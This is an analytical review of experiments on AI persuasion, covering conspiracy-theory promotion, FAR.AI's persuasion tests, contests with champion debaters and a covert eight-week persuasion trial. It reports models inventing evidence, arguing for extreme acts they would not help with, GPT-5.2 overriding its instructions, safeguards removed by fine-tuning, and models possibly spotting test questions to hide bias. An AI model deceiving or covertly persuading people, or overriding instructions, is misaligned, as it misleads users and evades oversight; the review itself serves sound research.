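In the first two experiments, GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. OpenAI's safeguards made no visible difference, and the versions with and without them each tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. One participant rated the idea that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour at 49. After GPT-4o made up evidence for it, the rating rose to 99.

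No participants had a control conversation, because earlier studies had found that one produced almost no change. The gap between the two groups is still solid evidence of persuasion, since participants were randomly assigned to a side. Whether the AI was equally persuasive in both directions is less certain. If people would have lowered their ratings by 2 points anyway, the true effects in the first experiment were about 15.6 points upwards and 10.1 downwards, so arguing for the conspiracy theories was more effective than arguing against them.

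Very large changes in belief were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group changed their rating by 40 points or more, compared with 7% in the other group. Some of that difference may come from the scale, because the average starting rating was 55 and nobody who starts above 60 can rise by 40 points.

People also thought better of the model when it misled them. They rated its arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 when it debunked the theories, and found it more informative and collaborative. Trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the misleading conversations and by 0.37 after the others. That gap is small, and in the second experiment it could have been chance. Participants had chosen theories they found half plausible, so the misleading model was agreeing with a suspicion they already had. Those who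 trusted AI more at the start were easier to persuade in either direction, so people who still trust a model after it misleads them might be easier to mislead again, though the experiments did not test this.

After each misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI might have lied to them, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had reached 99 ended at 10. But the conditions were ideal for a correction, because it came within minutes and the correcting model had the full transcript and the instructions to mislead. People misled outside a study aren't told afterward that the AI might have lied.

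In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Debunking lowered the proportion of people who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude and Grok promoted a theory, they raised that proportion by less than 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance, even though they had greatly changed people's private beliefs. People may be more careful about a claim when their reputation depends on it.

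The participants were undecided to begin with. The experiments don't show whether a model could convert a firm sceptic.

### Telling the model to be accurate

When the researchers required the AI to use accurate arguments, the share of false claims in conversations promoting conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The effect of promotion fell by almost two-thirds, while debunking worked about as well as before.

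There were two reasons for the drop. In 14.8% of the promoting conversations, GPT-4o did not make the case for the theory. It often started to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest it did argue for the theory, but with only 64% of the standard model's effect, or about 7.6 points. Putting the two together gives

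0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points,

close to the measured 4.6. By this rough calculation, the conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory account for slightly more than half of the drop, and weaker arguments account for the rest.

This helps answer a question the *Science* study of 19 models left open, whether fabrication makes AI more persuasive. Even when GPT-4o kept arguing for the theory, its effect was about a third smaller when it wasn't free to invent evidence. But it could persuade people without inventing much, since in the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which it promoted a theory still raised belief by about 11 points.

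A persuader can mislead with true statements by choosing which ones to include, a practice called paltering. For example, a model could say that NASA can't find the original recordings of the first Moon landing broadcast without mentioning that good copies survive. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately would find nothing wrong. Jones and Bergen saw no clear line between persuasion and manipulation in cases like this.

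A propagandist would leave out such an instruction, so it can work as a safeguard only if the developer or the company running the service puts it where users can't remove it.

### Ability and willingness

The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which behaved very differently from the other models. It promoted the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations in which the researchers told it to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused outright in 15.6%. On average, belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points (10.6 to 17.4). Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims in these conversations were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

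GPT-5.2 could clearly persuade, since it moved people 14 points in the opposite direction to the one the researchers asked for. The other three models argued fluently for whichever side they were assigned. Whether AI persuasion favours the truth therefore seems to depend much more on a model's training and instructions than on true claims being more persuasive.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, measure only whether a model is willing to try to persuade. In their test, which FAR.AI runs, the researchers tell a model to argue for each of 600 statements to a second model that plays a doubtful user. A third model judges whether the replies are attempts to persuade, and it agreed with human judges 84% of the time. Some statements are harmless, such as that cake is better than pie, while 100 encourage extreme acts such as torture and mass murder. Because a model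 plays the user, the researchers can test topics that would be unethical in an ordinary experiment.

*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, August 2025) found that a model might refuse to help with a crime and still urge someone else to commit it. GPT-4o refused every direct request for help with 100 extreme acts, but argued for 59 of them when instructed to persuade. FAR.AI told Google about its results and reported that a newer version of Gemini 2.5 was already more than 50 percentage points less likely to argue for extreme acts.

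The improvement did not last at Google. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (February 2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested the next generation:

| Developer | Extreme statements argued for, 2025 | Extreme statements argued for, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 59% | GPT-5.1: near zero |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Opus: about 30% | Claude Opus 4.5: near zero |
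| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: about 35% | Gemini 3 Pro: almost all |

Gemini's rate was about 90% when the model was set to do little reasoning before answering and about 25% when it was set to do a lot. The GPT and Claude models stayed near zero either way.

A model that refuses extreme requests may still comply with milder ones. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, which used different instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 97% of such requests.

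Someone who wants a model that will argue for conspiracy theories can also choose a different model or remove a model's safeguards. In early 2026, Begmuratov ran part of FAR.AI's test on four models that anyone can download, and they promoted conspiracy theories in 85% to 100% of cases. GPT-4o argued for at least 93% of the statements in every extreme category after FAR.AI removed its safeguards using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service.

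### When the aim comes from the model

Refusals protect against people who ask a model for something harmful. If a model had a harmful aim of its own, such as getting more access to a company's computers, it could try to persuade people without being asked, so there would be no request to refuse. In such a case, the model might build a user's trust over time to avoid detection, and Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that their test differs from this.

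*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) used FAR.AI's test without the instruction to persuade. A small Qwen model argued for 23% of the conspiracy theories that the simulated user doubted. The researchers then trained it on the non-deceptive arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study. Although these arguments were all on harmless topics, the trained model argued for 59% of the conspiracy theories, and the rate at which it argued for extreme acts rose from 0% to 4%.

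A developer could therefore make a model more likely to push harmful beliefs by training it to persuade people of harmless ones. But this result comes from one small model and one set of training data. The behavior also looks more like a habit of arguing than the pursuit of a goal, since the model had nothing to gain from what the user believed.

GPT-5.2's behaviour is more promising than a plain refusal. If its training gave it a general reluctance to state falsehoods, that would restrain it wherever the aim came from. But OpenAI may only have trained it to resist requests for misinformation, and the experiment doesn't show which. GPT-5.2 also overrode its instructions and persuaded people of the opposite. That turned out well because it was nearly always right about the theories, but a model that did the same in pursuit of a harmful aim would be dangerous.

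An instruction to be accurate would help only if the model followed it, and even then the model could mislead people with true statements or exploit their emotions. Gemini 3 Pro still used some manipulative tactics when Akbulut and colleagues told it not to deceive anyone. A separate fact-checking system would work even if the model ignored the instruction. It could catch a model that invents most of its evidence, as Gemini 3 Pro did for conspiracy theories, but it would help much less against one that chose its facts carefully.

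## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

None of those experiments included a human persuader, so a skilled person might have changed as many minds about conspiracy theories as the models did. The human persuaders in the GPT-4 debates and the paid quiz were ordinary members of the public. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. They registered their plans for each experiment beforehand, which makes it harder to pick the most favorable analysis afterwards.

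In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten positions on British politics, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with GPT-4o.

The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. All had instructions to present facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 study of 19 models.

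### The human persuaders

The researchers recruited four groups:

| Group | Number | Hourly pay | Notice | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | £12 | None | None |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days | 3 hours of tournament conversations |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days | Unpaid, in their own time |

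The tournament winners came from a three-week competition among 1,154 people from Prolific. Competitors tried to persuade a separate pool of participants, and the most persuasive advanced through four rounds. Roughly the top tenth of the field received invitations. Every elite debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which positions they expected to argue best, and all the groups argued those positions. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

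The top four persuaders in each expert group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, which averaged about £8 and would have been £15 if they had matched the AI.

The debaters and canvassers had good reason to try hard, but their expertise didn't fit the task perfectly. Competitive debaters learn to impress judges, who don't have to change their minds. The canvassers had the highest hourly pay but no practice on the platform, and they may have been used to talking rather than typing.

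### The size of the lead

AI beat every group. The table gives effects in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

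The debaters were 3.6 points more persuasive than ordinary people, and AI's lead over the debaters was larger than that. The two Claude models did best, according to *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders.

AI was ahead on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among participants who initially disagreed with the position, and somewhat larger among those who knew less about the issue. In the first two experiments, slightly more people dropped out of conversations with humans than with AI, but AI stayed ahead even under pessimistic assumptions about the missing answers.

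A few people could beat AI even if the average persuader doesn't, so the researchers estimated each persuader's effect separately. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same two experiments. But the individual estimates are imprecise, because each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment. If changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 18 of them is uncertain by about 9 points either way. The statistical model compensates by pulling each estimate towards the average for the persuader's group, which would also make an exceptional persuader look more ordinary. The experiments show that AI beats elite debaters as a group, but they can't rule out a rare individual who is as good as AI.

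### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Perhaps the debaters lost because they had never received feedback on how much they persuaded people, while the AI's instructions came from a study of tens of thousands of participants. So the researchers invited them back, and 43 spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and reread their own conversations. For each conversation, they could see how much they had persuaded the participant and what the AI would have written at any point.

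The debaters changed their style, writing 19% more words per message and making 54% more fact-checkable claims. But their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 point (−0.5 to 2.5), which could be due to chance, and AI was still 4.1 points ahead (2.5 to 5.7).

In the same experiment, the researchers limited some of the AI persuaders to a speed and length close to the debaters' own. These persuaders waited about 92 seconds and aimed for an average of 51 words instead of the usual 294.

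The models did not keep to the word limit reliably, so the researchers corrected the average instead of each message. Every day they gave each model a new target:

new target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the average they wanted, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the data they had collected. If a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the data, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51.

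When the AI was limited to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the limited one (2.8 to 5.5).

The slowed AI was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, who had prepared for weeks. It therefore seems to choose and word arguments about as well as an expert. The GPT-4 debates point the same way, since GPT-4 did at least as well as ordinary people while writing less.

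The experiment limited speed and length together, so it doesn't show which one mattered. The rules also slowed the human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and persuaders couldn't start typing while waiting for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in a prepared paragraph, which would recover some of the lost speed.

### Whether the number of claims explains it

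Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI wins because it fits more facts into a conversation. When they slowed the AI, it made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well their partner understood them fell about half as much.

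The number of claims, measured on a scale where each doubling counts equally, accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness across the different kinds of persuader. It also accounted for 89% among the human groups alone and 90% among the versions of AI. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

These percentages are less impressive than they look because they describe just a few averages. The first two experiments had only four human groups, counting the coached debaters separately. Four unrelated points would line up that well, in either direction, about once in 18 tries.

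The coached debaters also fit the pattern badly. Their 54% increase was about 1.6 claims, which implies a rise from about 3 per conversation to 4.6. The slowed AI made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive. If only the number of claims mattered, and going from 12 to 37 was worth 4.2 points, then going from 4.6 to 12 should be worth about 3.6. The measured difference was zero, and its interval excludes 3.6. Either human debaters persuade more with each claim, perhaps by choosing the one that answers a participant's particular doubt, or something else in the AI's longer replies contributes to their effect.

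This study, like the 2025 one, did not assign the number of claims at random, and longer replies also have room for clearer explanations, more answers to objections and more courtesy. A better test would vary only the number of facts the AI uses, keeping length and speed the same.

A rival explanation is that people are easier to persuade when they think they are talking to an AI, whatever it writes. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They all talked to a language model, but the researchers told some of them that it was a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in arguing with something whose opinion they can't change.

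Participants in the expert study could have guessed that they were talking to an AI when long, polished replies began to appear almost at once. They rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human than the fast one. The slowed AI may therefore have been less persuasive partly because people started to argue with it. The claims explanation better fits participants' ratings of what they learned, but both explanations could be true.

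### Good facts and bad ones

The psychologist Tom Stafford argues that it could be reassuring if facts do most of the persuading. In a comment on the study, which Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes at length, he sees nothing sinister in an AI that persuades by offering evidence, because what anyone can be persuaded of then depends on what can reasonably be claimed about reality.

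That requires people to notice when the evidence is bad, but participants in this study could hardly tell accurate partners from inaccurate ones. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, argues that people will stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable, and that these models will then become less persuasive. This could happen if fact-checkers or events exposed the errors, but it would probably be slow, because people won't learn much about a model's accuracy from talking to it. A model that is right about most things and wrong about a few might never lose people's trust.

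### Fifteen pence for charity

The fourth experiment tested whether participants would give up money, not just change an answer on a questionnaire. They received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation of about ten minutes, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The persuaders were Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose canvassers had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

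This time the researchers gave Claude a different strategy, which was to share concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. Earlier work by some of the same team had found that information-heavy conversations are good at changing opinions but less effective at getting people to take political action. So the explanation based on claims may not apply to behaviour in the same way.

In the latest version of the paper, from November 2026, AI's advantage was 14.7 percentage points of the £1 bonus, or about 15 pence per person.

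The first version, from June, described AI as "nearly 3x more effective" than the canvassers, and Clark and others repeated the figure. It came from comparing both with a control conversation, which gave an effect of 17.2 points for AI and 6.4 for the canvassers. But the canvassers' interval ran from 0.0 to 12.8, so they might have raised almost nothing extra, or about three-quarters as much as the AI. The ratio was therefore very uncertain, and a difference in pence is a better summary.

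Linch argues that the study overstates this result, because giving away part of a pound may have little to do with real decisions about donating. AppcoUK's figures support the objection. Its 22,583 donors gave an average of about £36.50, presumably from their own money rather than from a bonus they had just received. A canvasser's skill may lie in getting people to commit that much.

Participants also rated Claude above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how the conversation had affected them, including whether it had helped them plan to give. Claude's instructions called for only one of the seven approaches that these questions covered, and it may have used the others without being asked. But people who enjoy a conversation often rate everything about it more highly, which would produce the same pattern.

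### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited the participants back, typically ten months after their conversations in the first two experiments and about five months after those in the other two. AI's effect on opinions had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. Participants from the donation experiment received another £1, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

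The persuasive effect may fade mostly in the first weeks. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o's effect shrank by almost two-thirds within a month. At that monthly rate, less than 0.1 of the 12.9 points would have been left after five months, but 1.9 points remained. This suggests that the fading slows down, though the comparison is rough because the models and issues were different. The researchers also hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, and people who answer a survey months later may not be typical.

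Because the effects of persuasion fade, it is hard to change a country's opinions with one conversation per person. Fading matters less when someone needs a single decision soon. A campaign could talk to voters in the last days before an election, and a fraudster needs the victim to believe a story only until the money has gone. An AI trying to get a person to approve a request or reveal a password also needs the effect to last only until the person acts.

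### Paid attention

All the participants had agreed to a conversation and received about £12 an hour. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls this "easy-mode persuasion", because volunteers give a persuader their attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, also thinks persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, 2026).

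Tadepalli mentions a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters, of whom 1.7% replied. Even if every voter who replied had moved by 12.9 points, the average shift across everyone texted would have been about 0.2 points.

The need to get people's attention also limits how much money AI can save. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 with traditional methods. The saving is modest because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which AI does little to reduce.

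This objection is strongest for campaigns that have to interrupt people. Someone who asks an assistant for advice has already given it their attention. If the assistant or its developer had something to promote, the shortage of attention would protect people much less, although a later experiment found only weak effects in everyday use.

The experiments also paired participants with persuaders they didn't know. A friend or family doctor starts with trust that neither the debaters nor the AI had, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders people already know.

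Speech would change the contest too. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, while people talk at roughly 150. An AI speaking aloud would also have to slow down to a pace a listener could follow, so it would lose most of its advantage in word count. Humans might also gain from warmth and body language in person. However, the researchers point to recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and careful listening over video added nothing.

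The researchers published their data and 24 example conversations. They withheld the other conversations, partly because the full set could help someone train a more persuasive AI. Readers therefore can't judge how often the persuaders, human or AI, gave good reasons and how often they manipulated people.

### What "superhuman" can mean

Kobi Hackenburg, who led the study, previewed the results in a March 2026 talk titled *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?* and subtitled "The Science of Superhuman Persuasion". The paper's first title was *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. Its later title is more cautious, adding "in text-based dialogue". AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) also limits the finding to short text conversations.

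Within those limits, "superhuman" is a fair description. Speed is part of the ability, even if AI wins only because it writes faster. Chess programs examine far more positions than a grandmaster can, and their victories are still real. A participant who is persuaded after reading 37 claims has changed their mind just as much as one persuaded by a single brilliant sentence.

The experiments give no sign that AI has found ways of influencing people that no human could match, which the word can also suggest. AI only tied with the coached debaters when speed and length were the same. Its full effect was about 13 points on a 100-point scale among people willing to listen, and most of that was gone within months. Yudkowsky imagined a far more persuasive AI that could talk almost anyone into releasing it.

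Linch uses a much stricter standard, under which a superhuman persuader would have to be meaningfully better than people like Henry Kissinger at diplomacy or Bill Clinton in a political discussion. Linch also counts building relationships, holding the public's attention and spreading new ideologies as persuasion, and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional. The experiments don't contradict this, because they tested only a small part of these skills, but for the same reason they can't show that AI is superhuman at persuasion in general.

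Techdirt infers that AI will become more persuasive because its knowledge and speed keep improving, but more speed probably won't help much in a single conversation. Six replies of 294 words add up to nearly 1,800 words, which take about seven minutes to read, or half of a 14-minute conversation. Three times as many words would take over 20 minutes. To be much more persuasive in the same amount of time, future models will have to choose better facts or use the ones they have more skilfully.

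Speed would still affect how many conversations are possible. A million conversations of 14 minutes take about 233,000 hours, which would cost £33 million at the canvassers' rate in these experiments. One AI system can hold many of them at once for much less. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this could help small charities and people who can't afford a lawyer, as well as governments and large companies. Even if everyone has equal access to the models, it could also give power to AI developers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for.

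## Eight weeks of hidden persuasion in everyday use

In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball or sinus treatments. That was blatant, but a developer could also tell a model to slip in an opinion only where it fits the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well this would work on people who use an assistant for their own purposes.

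They built a working assistant with web search and voice, and emailed invitations to almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The default model was DeepSeek V3.2, and users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. The experiment ran through the summer of 2026:

- **22 June to 4 August.** People enrolled and got used to the assistant over about four weeks, with small payments for tasks such as planning a trip.
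- **4 August.** The researchers divided 3,160 active users at random into three groups.
- **5 August to 28 September.** Everyone used the assistant for eight weeks and earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.
- **27 September to 1 October.** Participants gave their opinions in a final survey, had a short chat with a bot inside the survey, and gave their opinions again.

For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, which is regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. Another 1,106 people had an ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also had an ordinary assistant, but their chat in the final survey was an open attempt to change their minds about the policy. The other two groups' survey chats were about autumn.

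Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits easily into conversations about jobs, money or automation. AI developers also have some interest in it as a response to unemployment caused by AI. The model had a hidden instruction to explain the policy and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation and only where it fitted. If a closing paragraph raised the subject awkwardly, a second model deleted that paragraph before the user saw it. Unlike the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment, participants had agreed to take part in a study and knew they might see persuasive material.

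### How often the topic came up

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on its home page, for all three groups. By the end, 60% had encountered the topic at least once.

These participants had about 65 conversations on average, and the assistant mentioned basic income in about two of them. Even then, its arguments against the policy often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits, and only 44% of the group ever had a conversation in which it clearly argued its assigned side.

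### A tenfold difference

The table compares each kind of persuasion with no persuasion, with 95% confidence intervals where Velez and colleagues give them in the main results.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Movement on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage-point change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

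The participants were not unusually stubborn. Moving 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5 is equivalent to moving about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is close to the shift AI achieved in its contest with champion debaters.

The effect of the hidden persuasion is barely distinguishable from zero. It passed the researchers' preregistered test, which checked only for movement in the intended direction, but the interval around the estimate just reaches zero. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no clear effect at any point and no sign of gradual build-up.

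The obvious explanation is that nobody can be persuaded by arguments they never see. To check it, suppose that the hidden instruction did nothing to the opinions of the 40% who never met the topic. The whole effect then came from the other 60%, who must have moved by an average of

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations.

That is about a sixth of the open conversation's effect. If low exposure were the only reason for the smaller effect, the people who came across the topic would have moved by 0.36, and the average for the whole group would have been about 0.22.

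The assumption could be wrong, because the instruction might have affected other answers, for instance by making them more pessimistic about jobs without naming the policy. If that moved the 40% who never came across the topic in the intended direction, the people who did come across it moved by even less than 0.06. If it moved the 40% the other way, those who came across the topic moved by more than 0.06.

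Velez and colleagues make a similar calculation, but count only people whose assistant argued its assigned side. Among those who answered the final survey, the instruction raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 (0.000 to 0.136). This calculation also assumes that a mention without a clear argument changed nobody's mind. Even the top of the range is well under half the effect of the open conversation.

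### Why the people it reached moved so little

A typical conversation with a hidden argument had only 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. A person who wants help with a budget and gets two sentences about basic income has little reason to think hard about them.

The open conversation also had an advantage in timing, because participants gave their opinions as soon as it ended but might have read a hidden argument weeks before giving theirs. Velez and colleagues looked separately at people who had given the assistant an opening to raise the policy in the 24 hours before the final survey. In this group, the effect on those who read the argument was about 0.14, or two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. The group was not a random sample, so the figure is only suggestive.

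Nobody knows how long the effect of the open conversation lasted, because the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey when the hidden effect turned out to be small. If it faded as fast as GPT-4o's effect on British policy opinions did in 2025, it would have fallen from 0.36 to about 0.13 within a month. Fading could therefore explain much of the tenfold difference.

The third of participants whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for persuasion had an average of 1.87 conversations containing hidden arguments, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. This is only weak evidence that repetition doesn't increase persuasion. If each such conversation added 0.03 standard deviations, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03, and a comparison of groups this size is uncertain by roughly 0.09 either way.

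An earlier trial on the same platform had a larger effect. In late July the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the assistant. It had a hidden instruction to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the rest a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was too small to detect after nine. The assistant hid its aim in this trial too, but it could argue at length because the conversation was already about social media. Secrecy therefore probably limited the effect in the main experiment less than having to be brief and wait for a chance to raise the subject.

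### Whether a determined company could do better

Persuasion was easier in the experiment than it would normally be in some respects, because opinions on the topic should move easily and participants were paid to keep talking. Other features made it harder. The researchers had not trained the models to persuade, and they deliberately kept the instruction restrained. Participants had also known the assistant for only a month or so, while Barnes's argument was about an assistant that someone has relied on for much longer. Participants who trusted the assistant beforehand moved more than those who did not (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

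A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but people might notice. Even with the restrained version, users rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They still used it as much as the other users did. Velez and colleagues add that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could detect it by sending the same questions over time and comparing the answers. This should work well if a company changes its chatbot's instructions, but less well if the model can recognise the test questions and leave its arguments out.

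Velez and colleagues also doubt that users raise politics often enough for a chatbot to have the chance to persuade them. They cite Anthropic's finding that elections and voting made up about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and requests for a voting recommendation about 0.01%. But a small share of conversations can still involve a large share of users. If every user had 200 conversations during a campaign and asked about the election in one of them, elections would account for only 0.5% of conversations.

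### Voters who sat down to an argument

Hause Lin and colleagues published the best-known experiments on AI and elections in *Nature* in December 2025. Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, people chatted briefly with a bot that argued for a candidate. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the chats moved potential voters towards the candidate they liked less. This happened even before the 2024 contest between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, though most Americans had presumably already heard plenty about both.

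Scientific American reports that David Rand, a senior author, sees the results as evidence against the view that people's political views are extremely hard to change. Tadepalli puts the effects at several times those of typical political ads. Velez and colleagues, by contrast, found that their hidden persuasion had about the same effect as a campaign ad.

The two results are consistent. Nature Asia notes that the voters knew the AI would try to persuade them, so their experience was closer to the open conversation than to the hidden one. They gave the bot several minutes of attention on a subject it had chosen, and being warned did not protect them. This suggests that a persuader who already has someone's attention may gain little by hiding its aim.

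### What happened in real campaigns

Tadepalli finds no sign that AI persuasion affected the American midterm elections of November 2026, though an effect might be expected if AI can move voters this much. By his account, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads and admitted that the ads had not been very effective. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost badly. Polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas a late swing caused by Republican ads should have made the polls underestimate Republicans.

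The inference from the results is weak. Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, or they may have spent most where they were already in trouble. Polls can miss by four points because they reach the wrong people or misjudge who will vote, and an error of that size would easily hide a one-point effect of AI. Voters whom an ad persuaded in September would also have told pollsters their new preference in October, so there would be no late swing. An ad made with AI also can't answer a viewer's objections, so its failure is weak evidence about how well AI persuades in conversation.

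Text-message canvassing resembles the experiments more closely. In the campaign where only 1.7% of voters replied to a chatbot, 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters. The chatbot had far more time with them than any persuader had in the laboratory, but the figures don't show whether it changed their votes.

According to Tadepalli, foreign influence operations, in which a government secretly tries to shape opinion abroad, have done no better. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT described five. None scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

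OpenAI had caught all of these operations, so one that passed for ordinary people might not have appeared in the report. The same problem affects Tadepalli's observation that the bots he sees on social media persuade nobody. The Zurich accounts earned deltas on ChangeMyView without anyone suggesting that they were AI, so a person who judges bots by the ones they notice will mostly be judging the unconvincing ones. Still, OpenAI's report is some evidence that producing fluent text isn't enough to attract an audience.

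The evidence from campaigns mostly supports Tadepalli's view that attention limits persuasion more than skill does. AI had already beaten skilled people in the laboratory, so a lack of skill can hardly explain why 98% of voters ignored a text message. The basic income experiment also indicates that reaching people is not enough if the persuader gets only two sentences of their attention.

### A few decision-makers instead of many voters

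Mass opinion may be the wrong thing to measure if the worry is a misaligned AI with its own aims. Such an AI could try to influence an official choosing a policy or an engineer deciding whether a system is safe to release, and might not need to persuade a million voters. If the official or engineer already consults it about their work, it has their attention and doesn't need to steer the conversation towards the subject.

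Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) questions the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. It summarises an experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. Fifty people experienced in causal inference (using data to estimate what causes what) worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They analysed invented data for a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or close an advisory service for farms.

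Before making that recommendation, each analyst made four choices, such as how to measure productivity, where an expert could defend either option. For each choice and for the recommendation, the researchers flipped a coin to decide which option the agent would favour. The agent had to make an honest case. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), it also had instructions to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

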